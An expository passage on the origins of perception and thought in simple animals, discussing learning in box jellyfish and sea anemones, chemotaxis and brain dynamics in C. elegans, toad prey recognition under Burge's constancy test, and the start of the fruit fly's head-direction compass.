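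A second experiment deals with that possibility. The researchers cut off rhopalia and placed them in front of a screen showing light grey bars, to which the rhopalia at first did not respond. They then paired the bars with a weak electric pulse that imitated a bump. After training, the rhopalia responded to the bars with the kind of signal they send when a jellyfish darts away from an obstacle. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that five training sessions were enough, and that the bars and pulses had no such effect when they were not synchronized. The rhopalia were therefore learning from the pairing, and could do so without the rest of the animal.

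Some researchers want more evidence. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that the team had tested few animals and that the animals' performance varied a lot. Catharine Rankin, a behavioural neuroscientist, told Scientific American that she would like to see whether the jellyfish stop avoiding the stripes when the stripes are no longer paired with bumps. Christie Sahley, who works in the same field, would test how long the memory lasts. Both tests concern what kind of learning this is, which matters for any comparison with other animals.

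### A sea anemone learns about light

The other 2023 result comes from the starlet sea anemone, which has a nerve net and no eyes but reacts to light. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, gave anemones a light and a mild electric shock together, 20 times over 50 minutes. The shock makes an anemone pull in its tentacles and mouth. Ten minutes after training, the researchers turned on the light alone and counted how many of the 36 animals in each group still pulled them in.

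| Training | Share that pulled in when the light came on |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |

The people scoring the videos did not know which group they were watching. In further experiments, software counted only animals that shrank by more than a tenth of their length, and the gap narrowed to 49 per cent against 24 per cent. The difference is still substantial. Both groups received lights and shocks, so the timing must have caused it.

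Results from this type of experiment call for caution. Light and shock were also the standard tools for training flatworms, but Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, found no learning with either old or modern versions of the procedure. This does not refute the anemone result, but Botton-Amiot and colleagues knew of only two earlier reports of such conditioning in anemones, neither of them replicated. Other laboratories need to repeat both of the 2023 findings.

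### Does the jellyfish perceive the root?

The jellyfish is a better candidate for perception than the headless frog, because it responds to an object it is not touching. It also seems to make mistakes. One could say that it misjudges a nearby wall as distant and corrects its estimate after bumping into it.

A simpler possibility is that the rhopalium triggers a turn whenever contrast passes a certain level, and each bump lowers that level. As long as contrast is the only cue and turning is the only response, this predicts the same behaviour as the idea that the jellyfish represents distance. Evidence that it represents distance might come from a second behaviour that depends on distance. If the bumps changed that behaviour too, without separate training, a lowered trigger for turning would not explain the change.

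A jellyfish that adjusts to murky water also achieves something like perceptual constancy, since it comes to turn at a suitable distance from roots even though they look fainter. But it apparently has to hit things first and cannot work out the distance from what it sees, so this is a borderline case of perception. There is no evidence of thought, because the animal or its rhopalium responded to the stripes or bars only while they were in view.

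### Unlimited associative learning

If learning marked the beginning of mind, even some single-celled organisms would qualify. *Stentor*, a single cell with no neurons, contracts when tapped but learns to ignore repeated taps, as Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* describes. Associative learning is more demanding, but a mouse's spinal cord, isolated from the brain, can still link the position of a leg with a shock.

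The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a stricter criterion, unlimited associative learning, as a mark of consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, use "unlimited" to mean that the animal could form more different associations than it could ever get through in its lifetime, not that its learning is free of all constraints. They list five abilities, and the 2023 experiments did not establish any of them in the box jellyfish.

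| Ability | Example | In the jellyfish experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about compound stimuli | Avoiding things that are black and yellow, buzz and have a certain smell | Not tested; the cue was simply faint stripes |
| Learning about novel stimuli | Learning that a sound with no previous significance predicts food | Not shown; darker stripes already make the animal turn |
| Second-order learning | Learning that a bell predicts food, then that a light predicts the bell, and responding to the light | Not tested |
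| Learning across a time gap (trace conditioning) | Blinking after a tone that ends shortly before a puff of air | Not tested; the stripes were still there at the bump |
| Revaluation | No longer working for a food after it has become unpleasant | Not tested |

The jellyfish combines sight and touch, but the stripes are the cue that predicts the bump, so the two don't form a compound stimulus in the required sense. The anemones haven't shown the full set either, since they learned about a plain light that came on together with the shock.

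Revaluation is also relevant to thought, because it can test whether the metronome made Pavlov's dogs represent food. An experimenter could make the food unpleasant without playing the metronome. If the dog salivates less the next time it hears the ticking, the sound must have brought to mind something about the food and its current value, because a direct connection from the sound to the salivary glands would not have changed.

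Ginsburg and Jablonka argue in two steps that unlimited associative learning is linked to consciousness. First, they list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly enough for a living thing to be conscious, including combining features into whole objects, making information available across the brain, attending selectively, and telling oneself apart from the world. Second, they argue that an animal needs all eight for unlimited associative learning. For example, it cannot learn about a black and yellow buzzing thing without combining those features, or connect events separated in time without holding on to information.

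On this basis they conjecture that most vertebrates are conscious, as are octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. The evidence is patchy even for these animals. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested second-order learning, time gaps and compound stimuli together. An animal that meets their criterion is probably conscious, but one that does not, such as the jellyfish, may be conscious anyway.

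### Objections to the proposal

The most direct challenge comes from unconscious learning in people. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Birch's review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments in which people learned to fear images they had not consciously seen. Ginsburg and Jablonka can accept this, because they expect simple associations to form without awareness. Unconscious learning across a time gap would be harder for them to explain. Clark and Squire found that people learned to respond to a tone that came shortly before a puff of air only if they had noticed the connection. But *Fishnition* cites evidence of the same kind of learning with cues hidden from awareness, and in patients in a vegetative state.

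Some of those patients may have been conscious without being able to show it. The results with hidden cues are harder to dismiss, because Birch and colleagues explicitly predicted that people could not learn across a time gap about a stimulus they did not experience. Defenders could keep the criterion by replying that only the full set of abilities counts, but they would have to give up one of its clearest predictions.

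Some philosophers reject the list of eight capacities because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents that state to itself. On this view, an animal could have all eight capacities and feel nothing. Birch and colleagues answer that nobody has given convincing evidence that consciousness requires this. They also consider the objection that an AI system might learn in an open-ended way with few of the eight capacities. They reply that conscious animals would have had to build such a system, so it would not count against a marker for how consciousness first evolved.

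Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, doubt that a major evolutionary transition should be defined by a capacity such as unlimited associative learning. Ordinary natural selection explains the capacity if it was useful when it first appeared, but its origin is a mystery if it was useful only for what it later made possible. They prefer to look at changes in how nervous systems are wired. This is a good objection to treating the capacity as a turning point in evolution, but a weaker objection to using it as evidence of consciousness, because a reliable sign of consciousness need not have changed the course of evolution.

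Even if the proposal is right, it does not give an exact line. Birch and colleagues first write that there is a line somewhere in nature between systems with and without experiences, but they later accept that the boundary is vague and that some cases will be disputed. Their criterion is vague too. An animal might learn across a gap of one second but not ten, or combine two features but not five, and learning does not become unlimited at any particular number of possible associations.

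## The nematode that finds food with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, fewer than a box jellyfish has in one of its four rhopalia. Unlike the jellyfish, it has a central brain in its head that coordinates the rest of the body. Biologists have named its neurons, mapped the roughly 7,000 connections between them and filmed the activity of most of its brain. If any animal with a brain acts only by reflex, this worm is a good candidate, and researchers are unusually well placed to test whether it does.

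### Climbing a gradient without a map

The worm eats bacteria and finds them partly by smell and taste. To move towards higher concentrations, it can compare what it senses now with what it sensed a moment ago. It cannot simply compare the two sides of its head. *A computational model of internal representations of chemical gradients in environments* (2018) points out that the worm's two main salt-sensing neurons are very close together.

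Pierce-Shimomura, Morse and Lockery (1999), in *The fundamental role of pirouettes in Caenorhabditis elegans chemotaxis*, tracked single worms in gradients of ammonium chloride or biotin, which both attract them. The worms alternated between smooth runs and bouts of frequent turning, which the researchers called pirouettes. A pirouette was most likely when the worm was heading down the gradient and least likely when it was heading up. Its likelihood depended on whether the concentration was rising or falling, rather than how high it was. The researchers also simulated a point that had the same tendency but otherwise moved at random, and it climbed gradients too.

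A simple example with made-up numbers shows why this works. Suppose a worm crawls at 0.2 millimetres per second, and its runs last 30 seconds when it is heading straight up the gradient but only 15 seconds when it is heading straight down:

distance up = 0.2 × 30 = 6 mm

distance down = 0.2 × 15 = 3 mm

net gain = 6 − 3 = 3 mm every 45 seconds

The worm approaches the food at a third of its crawling speed just by keeping going for longer when the concentration is rising. Real worms do worse than this because they also run sideways and spend time turning, and they may crawl more slowly too. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an average speed of 0.15 millimetres per second for ordinary worms, which would cut the gain to 2.25 millimetres.

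*Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* (2018) notes that single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, also climb gradients by turning more often when the concentration falls.

The worm also steers, as Iino and Yoshida described in 2009. It crawls by bending from side to side, so its head keeps sweeping through slightly different concentrations. If the taste is stronger whenever the head swings one way, the worm gradually curves that way. But steering alone does not seem to be enough. *NPR-9, a Galanin-Like G-Protein Coupled Receptor, and GLR-1 Regulate Interneuronal Circuitry* (2016) reported that mutant worms that could turn but rarely backed up were poor at reaching an attractive smell.

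In *Neural Sequences Underlying Directed Turning in C. elegans*, Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that the worm's sharp turns improve its direction more often than they would by chance. Researchers had long thought that each sharp turn pointed the worm in a random direction, and that it kept turning until it faced a better way. Kramer, Wan and colleagues measured individual turns as worms approached one smell or avoided another, then compared them with a shuffled version that paired each worm's starting direction with a turn from another moment in the same video. Worms that were further off course made bigger turns and were slightly more likely to turn to the correct side.

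A worm usually backs up for several seconds before it turns. Longer reversals were no more likely than shorter ones to end in a turn to the correct side, which suggests that the worm does not choose the side by sampling the smell as it reverses. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes the worms as "more skillful and intentional". "Skillful" is fair, but "intentional" overstates the evidence, because the preference for the correct side was small and the worm could have picked up the information it needed from the swings of its head before it reversed.

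### From smell to movement

The neurons of *C. elegans* have names made of letters. For some attractive smells, the main route from the nose to a reversal is:

AWC → AIB → RIM → AVA → motor neurons → muscles

AWC is a pair of smell-sensing neurons that become less active when a smell arrives and more active when it fades. AIB and RIM are interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons, and the AVA pair drives the motor neurons for crawling backwards. In *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, Gordus, Pokala and colleagues (2015) made worms reverse by using light to activate any one of these four types. A fading smell also activates AWC, so it can lead to a reversal. Other neurons, including SMD and RIV, then bend the head into a turn as the worm starts forward again. Kramer and colleagues found that the worm needs tyramine, a chemical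 that RIM releases, to coordinate this sequence.

Taste uses different sensory neurons, and their roles are less clear. The two main salt sensors are ASEL and ASER. In a computer model in *Plasticity in gustatory and nociceptive neurons controls decision making in C. elegans* (2021), ASEL controls steering and ASER controls pirouettes. But according to *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* (2021), signals from ASER are enough to produce both in fed worms.

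### The same smell, different responses

The smell pathway is much less predictable than a knee-jerk reflex, though it has only a few more synapses. The AWC neuron responds to a smell almost every time, but the worm responds only some of the time. This is true even when the smell is a thousand times stronger than the weakest one the worm can detect, so a failure to detect the smell doesn't explain the difference.

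To find out where the variation comes from, Gordus and colleagues held worms in a tiny chamber, gave them an attractive smell for a minute and recorded AIB, RIM and AVA together. Each type of neuron tended to be either highly active or nearly silent, and the three often switched at the same time. The effect of the smell depended on which neurons were active when it arrived. If only AIB was active, the smell always silenced it. If all three were active, the smell often silenced them within seconds, but sometimes it took much longer or had no effect.

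The unreliability comes partly from RIM, which sends signals back to AIB. When tetanus toxin blocked RIM's chemical synapses, more than 80 per cent of the active neurons switched off quickly in response to the smell. Freely crawling worms with the same block also responded more reliably. Gordus and colleagues suggest that the unreliability can be useful, because a worm that always responded in the same way could get stuck.

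Even stretch reflexes vary, so variation alone does not distinguish this response from a reflex. But the worm's neurons switch between active and silent states even when its surroundings stay the same, so the smell acts on a network whose activity is already changing on its own. A state can last from a few seconds to several minutes, though these timings may be unusual because the worms were restrained and most of the recordings involved a drug that could affect their neurons. In crawling worms, the active periods were shorter.

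### Filming the whole brain

AIB, RIM and AVA belong to a much larger pattern of activity. Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, held five worms still for 18 minutes each and recorded 107 to 131 neurons in each. Much of the activity was shared across neurons, and three combined patterns accounted for 65 per cent of the variation. The brain's activity repeatedly cycled through similar states.

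The team recorded selected neurons in crawling worms and matched parts of this loop to crawling forward, slowing down, reversing and turning. The loop continued in the restrained worms, which could not make these movements. When the researchers silenced AVA in crawling worms, the worms could no longer reverse, but they often paused and then turned. RIM was active during the pauses, as it normally is during a reversal, so part of the command to reverse remained without the movement.

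When the researchers switched the oxygen level between 4 and 21 per cent, the command to reverse became more likely at the higher level, but the overall shape of the loop stayed the same. Kato and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that signals mainly pass forward from the senses to the muscles. Barron and colleagues accept that the worm has recurrent connections but still class its overall organisation as feed-forward.

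Restrained worms might have unusual brain activity, so it was important to record moving ones. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings from more than 60 moving worms. In 14 worms exploring sparse food, the recordings covered an average of 143 neurons per worm, about 83 of which had activity related to the worm's speed, head bending or feeding. Some neurons tracked what the worm was doing at that moment, while others reflected its movements over the previous half-minute or so. About 30 per cent of neurons changed how their activity related to behaviour when the worm's state changed.

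These are correlations, so a neuron might be active because it is causing a movement or because it is receiving signals about one. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2018) cites recordings in mice that also show widespread activity related to movement.

Randi and colleagues tested cause and effect directly by activating neurons one at a time with light in 113 restrained worms and watching how others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed their strict test for a reliable signal from one neuron to the other. The results were a poor match for predictions from the wiring diagram. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, while some without a direct connection had a strong effect.

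One reason is that neurons can also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. In mutants that cannot release these chemicals properly, three types of neuron that normally respond strongly to RID responded weakly or not at all. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through such chemicals. But the worms carried so many added genes that they crawled at less than a quarter of the normal speed, and their neurons may not signal normally either.

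More recent work tries to model these changing influences. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) treats the influence of neurons on one another as varying from moment to moment, and argues that the wiring diagram alone cannot explain how the worm adapts. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control crawling. Without any stimulus, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forward, so here too a stimulus acts on a network that already has a tendency of its own.

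### A memory for salt, but not for places

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have argued that nematodes, unlike insects, have no integrated model of the space around them. The worm's memory might seem to count against this. A worm tends to look for the salt concentration at which it has fed, so the same taste can have opposite effects depending on its past. After living at a high salt level, it moves towards more salt, but after living without salt, it turns more often when the concentration rises, which takes it towards less salt.

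But the worm is remembering a concentration rather than a place. The memory only has to change how the worm responds to rising and falling salt, and the worm can then reach that concentration by the same method of climbing or descending a gradient. A worm with a map could return to a patch of food after the smell or taste had disappeared, perhaps by a shorter route. These experiments do not show a worm doing this. Some of its neurons do keep a trace of recent movement, which could be useful for building a map, but the worm could not work out its position from its speed without also knowing its direction.

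On food, the worm alternates between roaming widely and staying in a small area, and *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (2023) describes a lasting state in which it seems to flee. These internal states help explain why the worm responds differently at different times, but it could have them without representing where anything is.

Barron and colleagues also credit worms with context learning, which means learning that a cue means different things in different surroundings. Their list covers worms in general, so it is weaker evidence about *C. elegans*. Even if this species is capable of context learning, a worm could learn that a smell signals food only on salty ground without learning how that ground is laid out. Barron and Klein's claim therefore fits the evidence, although failing to find a map doesn't prove that there isn't one.

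The worm's response to the gradient is a borderline case of perception. Its turns correct errors in its direction, and it responds to changes in concentration across different background levels, which is a little like perceptual constancy. But single cells also adjust to background levels, and the worm could correct its course by detecting changes at its head without representing a food source ahead.

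The case for thought is weaker. The restrained worm's brain produces commands for movements that never happen, which Sechenov might have called thought, but there is no sign that the worm uses these commands to try out a reversal before making one. Its memory for salt is a better candidate because it concerns a past meal, but as far as these experiments show, the memory only changes how the worm responds to the salt it is tasting. A revaluation test, like the one suggested for Pavlov's dogs, could show whether the salt makes the worm recall the food itself.

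## The toad that tells prey from other moving things

Frogs and toads hunt by sight. The headless frog responded only to acid on its skin, but a hungry toad with its brain intact turns towards a passing beetle, walks up to it and snaps. Researchers have traced much of the pathway from the toad's eye to its tongue. Philosophers who disagree about where perception begins often argue about this animal, because it catches beetles well but also attacks strips of cardboard.

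### From eye to tongue

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues note that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food if none of it moves. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the frog's eye with spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues used things a frog might care about. They placed a metal hemisphere in front of the eye, moved objects around the hemisphere's inner surface with magnets, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve.

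Most fibres were of four kinds, which responded to sharp edges, small dark objects, moving edges and dimming. The small-object fibres responded when a dark spot up to about 3 degrees across entered their part of the visual field, and kept responding if it stopped there. They did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object and the photograph moved together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and thought the eye's operations had more "the flavor of perception than of sensation".

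Jörg-Peter Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls later refuted the idea that any one class of retinal cell works as a bug detector. Ewert started from what toads will try to catch and looked for the detector deeper in the brain.

He moved black shapes around common toads and counted how often the toads turned towards them. A bar attracted the toads when it moved along its length, like a worm, but not when it moved crosswise. Up to a point, a longer bar moving lengthwise attracted them more. The toads were responding to the bar's shape in relation to its movement, because a horizontal bar attracted them when it moved horizontally but not when it moved vertically. Young toads make this distinction after metamorphosis without any practice at catching prey.

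The responsible cells are in the optic tectum, the part of the brain that nineteenth-century experimenters called the optic lobes. The pretectal area, just in front of it, also receives signals from the eye. The main connections are:

eye → tectum → motor centres in the hindbrain → jaw and tongue

eye → pretectal area → inhibition of the tectum

Certain tectal cells, which Ewert calls T5.2, receive both excitation and inhibition. Very roughly:

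response = excitation from length along the path − inhibition from width across it

A bar moving lengthwise produces plenty of excitation and little inhibition, and turning it crosswise reverses this. In freely moving toads, a T5.2 cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards a worm-like bar. A crosswise bar produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating this part of the tectum makes a toad turn or snap even with no prey present.

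Ewert then destroyed the pretectal area on the same side of the brain while recording from the same cell. The cell now fired strongly in response to the crosswise bar, and the toad turned towards it. Toads with this damage treat every moving thing as prey and no longer flee. They even try to catch stationary things that seem to move because the toads are moving. The ability to tell prey from other things therefore depends on inhibition from the pretectal area.

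David Ingle found in 1973 that frogs use partly separate pathways for catching prey and avoiding obstacles. Each eye normally connects to the tectum on the opposite side. Frogs can regrow a cut optic nerve, and Lettvin and colleagues had found that the fibres return to their original places. Ingle removed the tectum on one side, so the fibres that belonged there grew into the tectum on the other side. When prey appeared to the eye with the rerouted fibres, the frogs snapped at the mirror-image position on the other side. But they still avoided barriers seen with that eye, because its connections to the pretectal area were intact. It is therefore risky to assume that everything a frog does draws on one picture of its surroundings.

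### Burge's test

This circuit is more complicated than the one behind the knee jerk, but it might still be only a trigger. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the American philosopher Tyler Burge proposed a way to tell perception from mere triggering. He starts from the fact that the light reaching the eye never determines what is out there. For example, a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. A visual system that only registers the image cannot tell them apart, but one that perceives has some way of getting from the image to its likely cause.

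Burge thinks that perceptual constancies, such as those for size, colour and shape, do this. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. He classes anything less as sensory registration.

This is why Burge says that perception can be accurate or inaccurate. People can describe a thermostat as "mistaken" about the temperature, but this adds nothing to what its wiring already explains. Burge argues that to explain a constancy, scientists need the idea of accuracy to account for how very different stimulation leads to the same result, and why the result is sometimes an illusion. He accepts that anatomy forms a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, but he calls the difference between sensation and perception a "cut in nature".

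The test does not require language, concepts or awareness, so an animal as simple as a toad could pass.

### Real size or size in the eye

Suppose a toad sees a worm 2 centimetres long from 10 centimetres away, and then another, 4 centimetres long, from 20 centimetres away. The angle each takes up in its visual field is:

angle = 2 × arctan(length ÷ (2 × distance))

near worm: 2 × arctan(2 ÷ 20) = 11.4 degrees

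far worm: 2 × arctan(4 ÷ 40) = 11.4 degrees

A small worm nearby and a larger one farther away can both span about 11 degrees of a toad's view. If the toad responded only to that angle, it would treat both worms alike. To tell them apart by size, it must also take distance into account.

Ewert reports that toads' prey-catching depends, within limits, on the real size of a moving object, even when its distance varies. When he and his colleagues moved squares of different sizes around freely moving toads at different distances, cells in the eye responded to the angle each square covered in the toad's view, but cells in the tectum responded to its real size. In toads paralysed with a drug, the tectal cells responded to the angle, as the eye cells did. Perhaps a toad needs to move to judge distance, since nearby things then shift more across its eye than distant ones. Ingle and a colleague reported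 in 1977 that frogs also choose prey by real size.

Toads have more than one way to judge distance. Those that can use only one eye judge it as accurately as those using both. Drugs that affect how the eye focuses make accurate judgement impossible for one-eyed toads but don't significantly affect two-eyed ones. One-eyed toads therefore seem to rely on how their lens is focused, while two-eyed toads can judge distance without this cue.

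Frogs and toads also have several behaviours that depend on distance, which is the kind of evidence missing for the box jellyfish. *Prey orienting in frogs* describes how a frog snaps at near prey but switches rather abruptly to hopping when the prey is beyond a certain distance. A toad separated from its prey by a chasm leaps across if the chasm is deep but narrow, steps down into it if it is shallow, and turns away if it is wide and deep.

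When a worm is more than 10 to 15 centimetres behind a paling fence, toads tend to walk around the fence to reach it. When the worm is closer to the fence, they go straight for it. The changeover distance is the same whether the toad starts 10 or 30 centimetres from the fence, although the scene looks quite different from the two positions. The toad is responding to the distance between the fence and the worm, without touching either.

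Toads could manage this without a single internal map. Ingle suggested that a fence activates pretectal cells, which inhibit the part of the tectum that corresponds to the fence's position. The most active tectal cells would then be the ones that represent a place just beyond the fence's edge, and the toad would turn there. This explains how a toad aims its detour, but does not by itself explain why the choice to detour depends on how far the worm is behind the fence. At least for that choice, the toad must somehow combine its distances to the worm and the fence.

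On Burge's test, then, the toad perceives size, while the "bug perceivers" in the frog's eye only register the image, because they respond to angular size. Burge's boundary between registration and perception therefore lies within the animal, somewhere between its eye and its tectum.

There is less reason to say that the toad thinks. Once it sets off towards a worm, it walks the same distance even if the worm vanishes, so something in its nervous system still guides it towards prey it can no longer see. But it settled where to go while the worm was in view, and it is only completing that movement, without correcting its course until it pauses.

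### Objections to the test

Burge's proposal has met three kinds of criticism. Lauren Olin, in *Burge on Perception and Sensation* (2016), argues that he has not adequately distinguished perception from mere sensation. The frog's eye shows why the two are hard to separate. Lettvin and colleagues dimmed the light about 300-fold and found that the fibres responded to edges and small objects almost as before. This looks like a constancy, but the same cells fail the test for size.

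Burge could reply that a cell can ignore overall brightness by comparing neighbouring patches of light. The contrast between two patches is already in the image, so the cell is still responding to the image rather than to what caused it. This is a good reply, but it means a steady response is not enough to show perception. We also need to know how the animal produces it.

Peter Schulte, in *The Nature of Perceptual Constancies* (2021), argues that philosophers cannot settle the debate about Burge until they have a clear account of what constancies are, and he finds the existing definitions unsatisfactory. The definition matters here. If a constancy is the capacity to *represent* something as the same, we must know whether the toad represents anything before we can apply the test. If it is only the capacity to *respond* in the same way, far too much qualifies, including the retinal fibres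 in dim light and single cells that adjust to background levels of a chemical.

An intermediate definition of perception might require the animal to separate the effects of the object on the image from those of the viewing conditions. To judge size, for example, the animal would have to use signals about distance to interpret the image. The tectal cells of a moving toad do this, but the cells in its eye do not. Researchers can test for this ability without first deciding whether the toad represents anything. But a simple machine with a camera and a rangefinder could do it too, so anyone who accepts this definition must either say that the machine perceives or add another condition.

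*Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, argues that Burge misdescribes the science in two ways. First, a visual system can represent things beyond the image on the eye without a constancy. People see distance partly by comparing the slightly different images in their two eyes, and this comparison does not itself keep the perceived size, shape or colour of anything stable. Burge says it provides "distance constancy", because a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists recognise no such constancy. They add that a surface's perceived lightness also stays the same when its shape changes, but nobody calls that lightness constancy.

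The toad supports them on this point. It needs information about distance to work out size, and it would be odd if its judgement of distance became perception only when the toad used it to judge size. Burge could drop the claim that constancy is necessary for perception and still argue that the toad perceives, because that argument requires only that constancy be sufficient.

Their second criticism would undermine that case too. They deny that constancies, or the built-in assumptions that help a visual system interpret an image, have any deep connection with states that are accurate or inaccurate. Some philosophers hold that to perceive a worm is to stand in a direct relation to the worm rather than to represent it. These philosophers can accept that the brain contains representations that make perception possible, but deny that the perceiving animal is in a representational state. Burge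 replies that psychologists present their theories as accounts of perception itself and test them against people's reports of what they see, though toads can't give such reports.

Speaking of accuracy is more justified in the toad's case, because one wrong estimate of distance would explain two mistakes. A toad that took a worm to be further away than it was should snap at the wrong distance and also overestimate the worm's size. An experimenter could test this by interfering with the focusing of a one-eyed toad and seeing whether its choice of prey changed along with its aim. If each behaviour went wrong in its own way, as with Ingle's frogs, it would be less useful to say the toad had misjudged the distance.

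### A fly, food or a small dark thing

If the toad does represent its prey, it is unclear what it represents the prey as. "Fly" or "worm" is too specific, because toads also eat beetles, woodlice and millipedes. Ewert ties the signal to a category, roughly anything fairly narrow that moves in the direction of its length. Most such things in the wild are edible, so "food" fits equally well. The difference matters when a toad responds to a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise. The toad is wrong if it represents the strip as food, but right if it represents it as a narrow thing moving lengthwise, even though it can't eat it.

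Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, argues that the signal means food because the systems that use it, the toad's jaw, tongue and stomach, can do what evolution selected them to do only if food is there. Karen Neander, who discussed Ewert's toads in detail in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at what evolution selected the visual cells to respond to. They can respond to nutritious things only by responding to a shape and a way of moving, so she thinks they represent that shape and movement. She counts it as misperception when a toad with pretectal damage treats a large square as prey, because its visual system is malfunctioning, but not when a healthy toad snaps at cardboard.

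Fred Dretske raised a more general worry in 1986, using bacteria that follow the Earth's magnetic field down to the low-oxygen water they need. A bar magnet can lead them to their deaths. Dretske thought that nothing in such a simple creature settles whether its magnetic sensor is misrepresenting where the oxygen is low or correctly representing the magnet's field. The question is easier to answer if an animal can reach the same internal state in response to several cues, since it is then harder to say that the state represents any one of them. It is easier still if the animal can learn new cues, because the list of cues is then open-ended.

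The toad partly meets both conditions. It has more than one way of judging distance, so its tectal cells are unlikely to represent just an angle or the focus of a lens. Toads can also learn. A toad repeatedly fed mealworms by hand starts to treat the hand, and other large moving objects, as prey. Damaging a particular part of the forebrain abolishes this learning, and the toad's old preferences return.

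Neander's answer fits the untrained toad's vision best, because Ewert could predict the toad's behaviour from shape, size and movement, without mentioning nutritional value. It also fits a mistake that toads make. When a black bar moves against a white background, they snap at its front end, where a worm's head would be. When the bar is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. Both times they aim at the place where the light dims. A toad that recognised a worm as a worm would still snap at the head when the colours changed. Millikan's answer is more useful for explaining why toads have this visual system, and perhaps for explaining the trained toad, which hunts a hand that looks nothing like its natural prey.

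Burge rejects the idea, which he attributes to Dretske and Millikan, that biological function can explain error. In an example described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagines an animal whose predator alarm goes off too often. The false alarms might help it survive by keeping it strong and agile, but they would still be false. This is a good argument against anyone who equates error with harm. Millikan can answer that the alarm's function is to help the animal escape predators, which it can do only when a predator is there. A false alarm would then be an error even if the exercise is healthy.

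### How much constancy is enough?

Even if Burge is right about what perception is, constancy does not provide an exact line. An animal can have constancy for one property and not another. Ganson and colleagues note that human vision has many constancies but human smell has none, so on Burge's view smell is only registration. Constancy can also hold over a limited range, as it does in toads.

Within that range it can be partial. Suppose a toad's favourite prey at 10 centimetres is 2 centimetres long. If it judges entirely by real size, its favourite at 20 centimetres will also be 2 centimetres long. If it judges entirely by angle, its favourite will be 4 centimetres long. A toad that prefers 3 centimetres is exactly halfway between:

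constancy = (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5

Nothing special happens at any value of size constancy between 0 and 1. If any constancy above 0 counted as perception, an animal that corrected for distance by one per cent, at one distance, would perceive size, while an animal that made no correction would only register it, even though the two would behave almost identically.

Midwife toads about two weeks past metamorphosis are a borderline case of perceiving size. They judge prey mainly by visual angle, but with distant objects they show some tendency to go by real size. About six months later, they can judge real size by taking distance into account, and they may not need experience to develop this ability.

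Burge's "cut in nature" is more convincing as a difference in organisation. A circuit that combines the image with distance can respond to an object's actual size, which no trigger set to a fixed angle can do, however finely evolution tunes it. But an animal can acquire such a circuit gradually, and the young midwife toad already uses distance a little while still relying mostly on the angle.

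## The fruit fly's internal compass

A ring of cells in the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* works as a compass. It represents only the direction the fly is facing, but it continues to do so in the dark. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that brains contain small working models of the world, though he had little physiological evidence. The compass is one such model, and researchers can now watch it change as a fly turns, alter it with a laser, and trace much of the wiring between it and the neurons that steer the fly.

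### A bump of activity

The ring lies in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman reported in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* what the ring's cells do while a fly walks. They held the fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on a surrounding screen rotated, as if the fly had turned in a real place. The flies carried a protein that makes the compass cells glow when active.

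When the screen showed a vertical stripe, one patch of the ring lit up. This patch, called the bump, moved round the ring as the fly turned. Researchers could tell from its position which way the fly was facing relative to the stripe.

A scene with several shapes produced a single bump, about as wide as the one produced by a single stripe. If the bump were just an image of what the fly saw, it should have been wider and more complicated. Two identical stripes also produced only one bump. Occasionally it shifted to a new position relative to the stripes, perhaps because the fly could not tell them apart.

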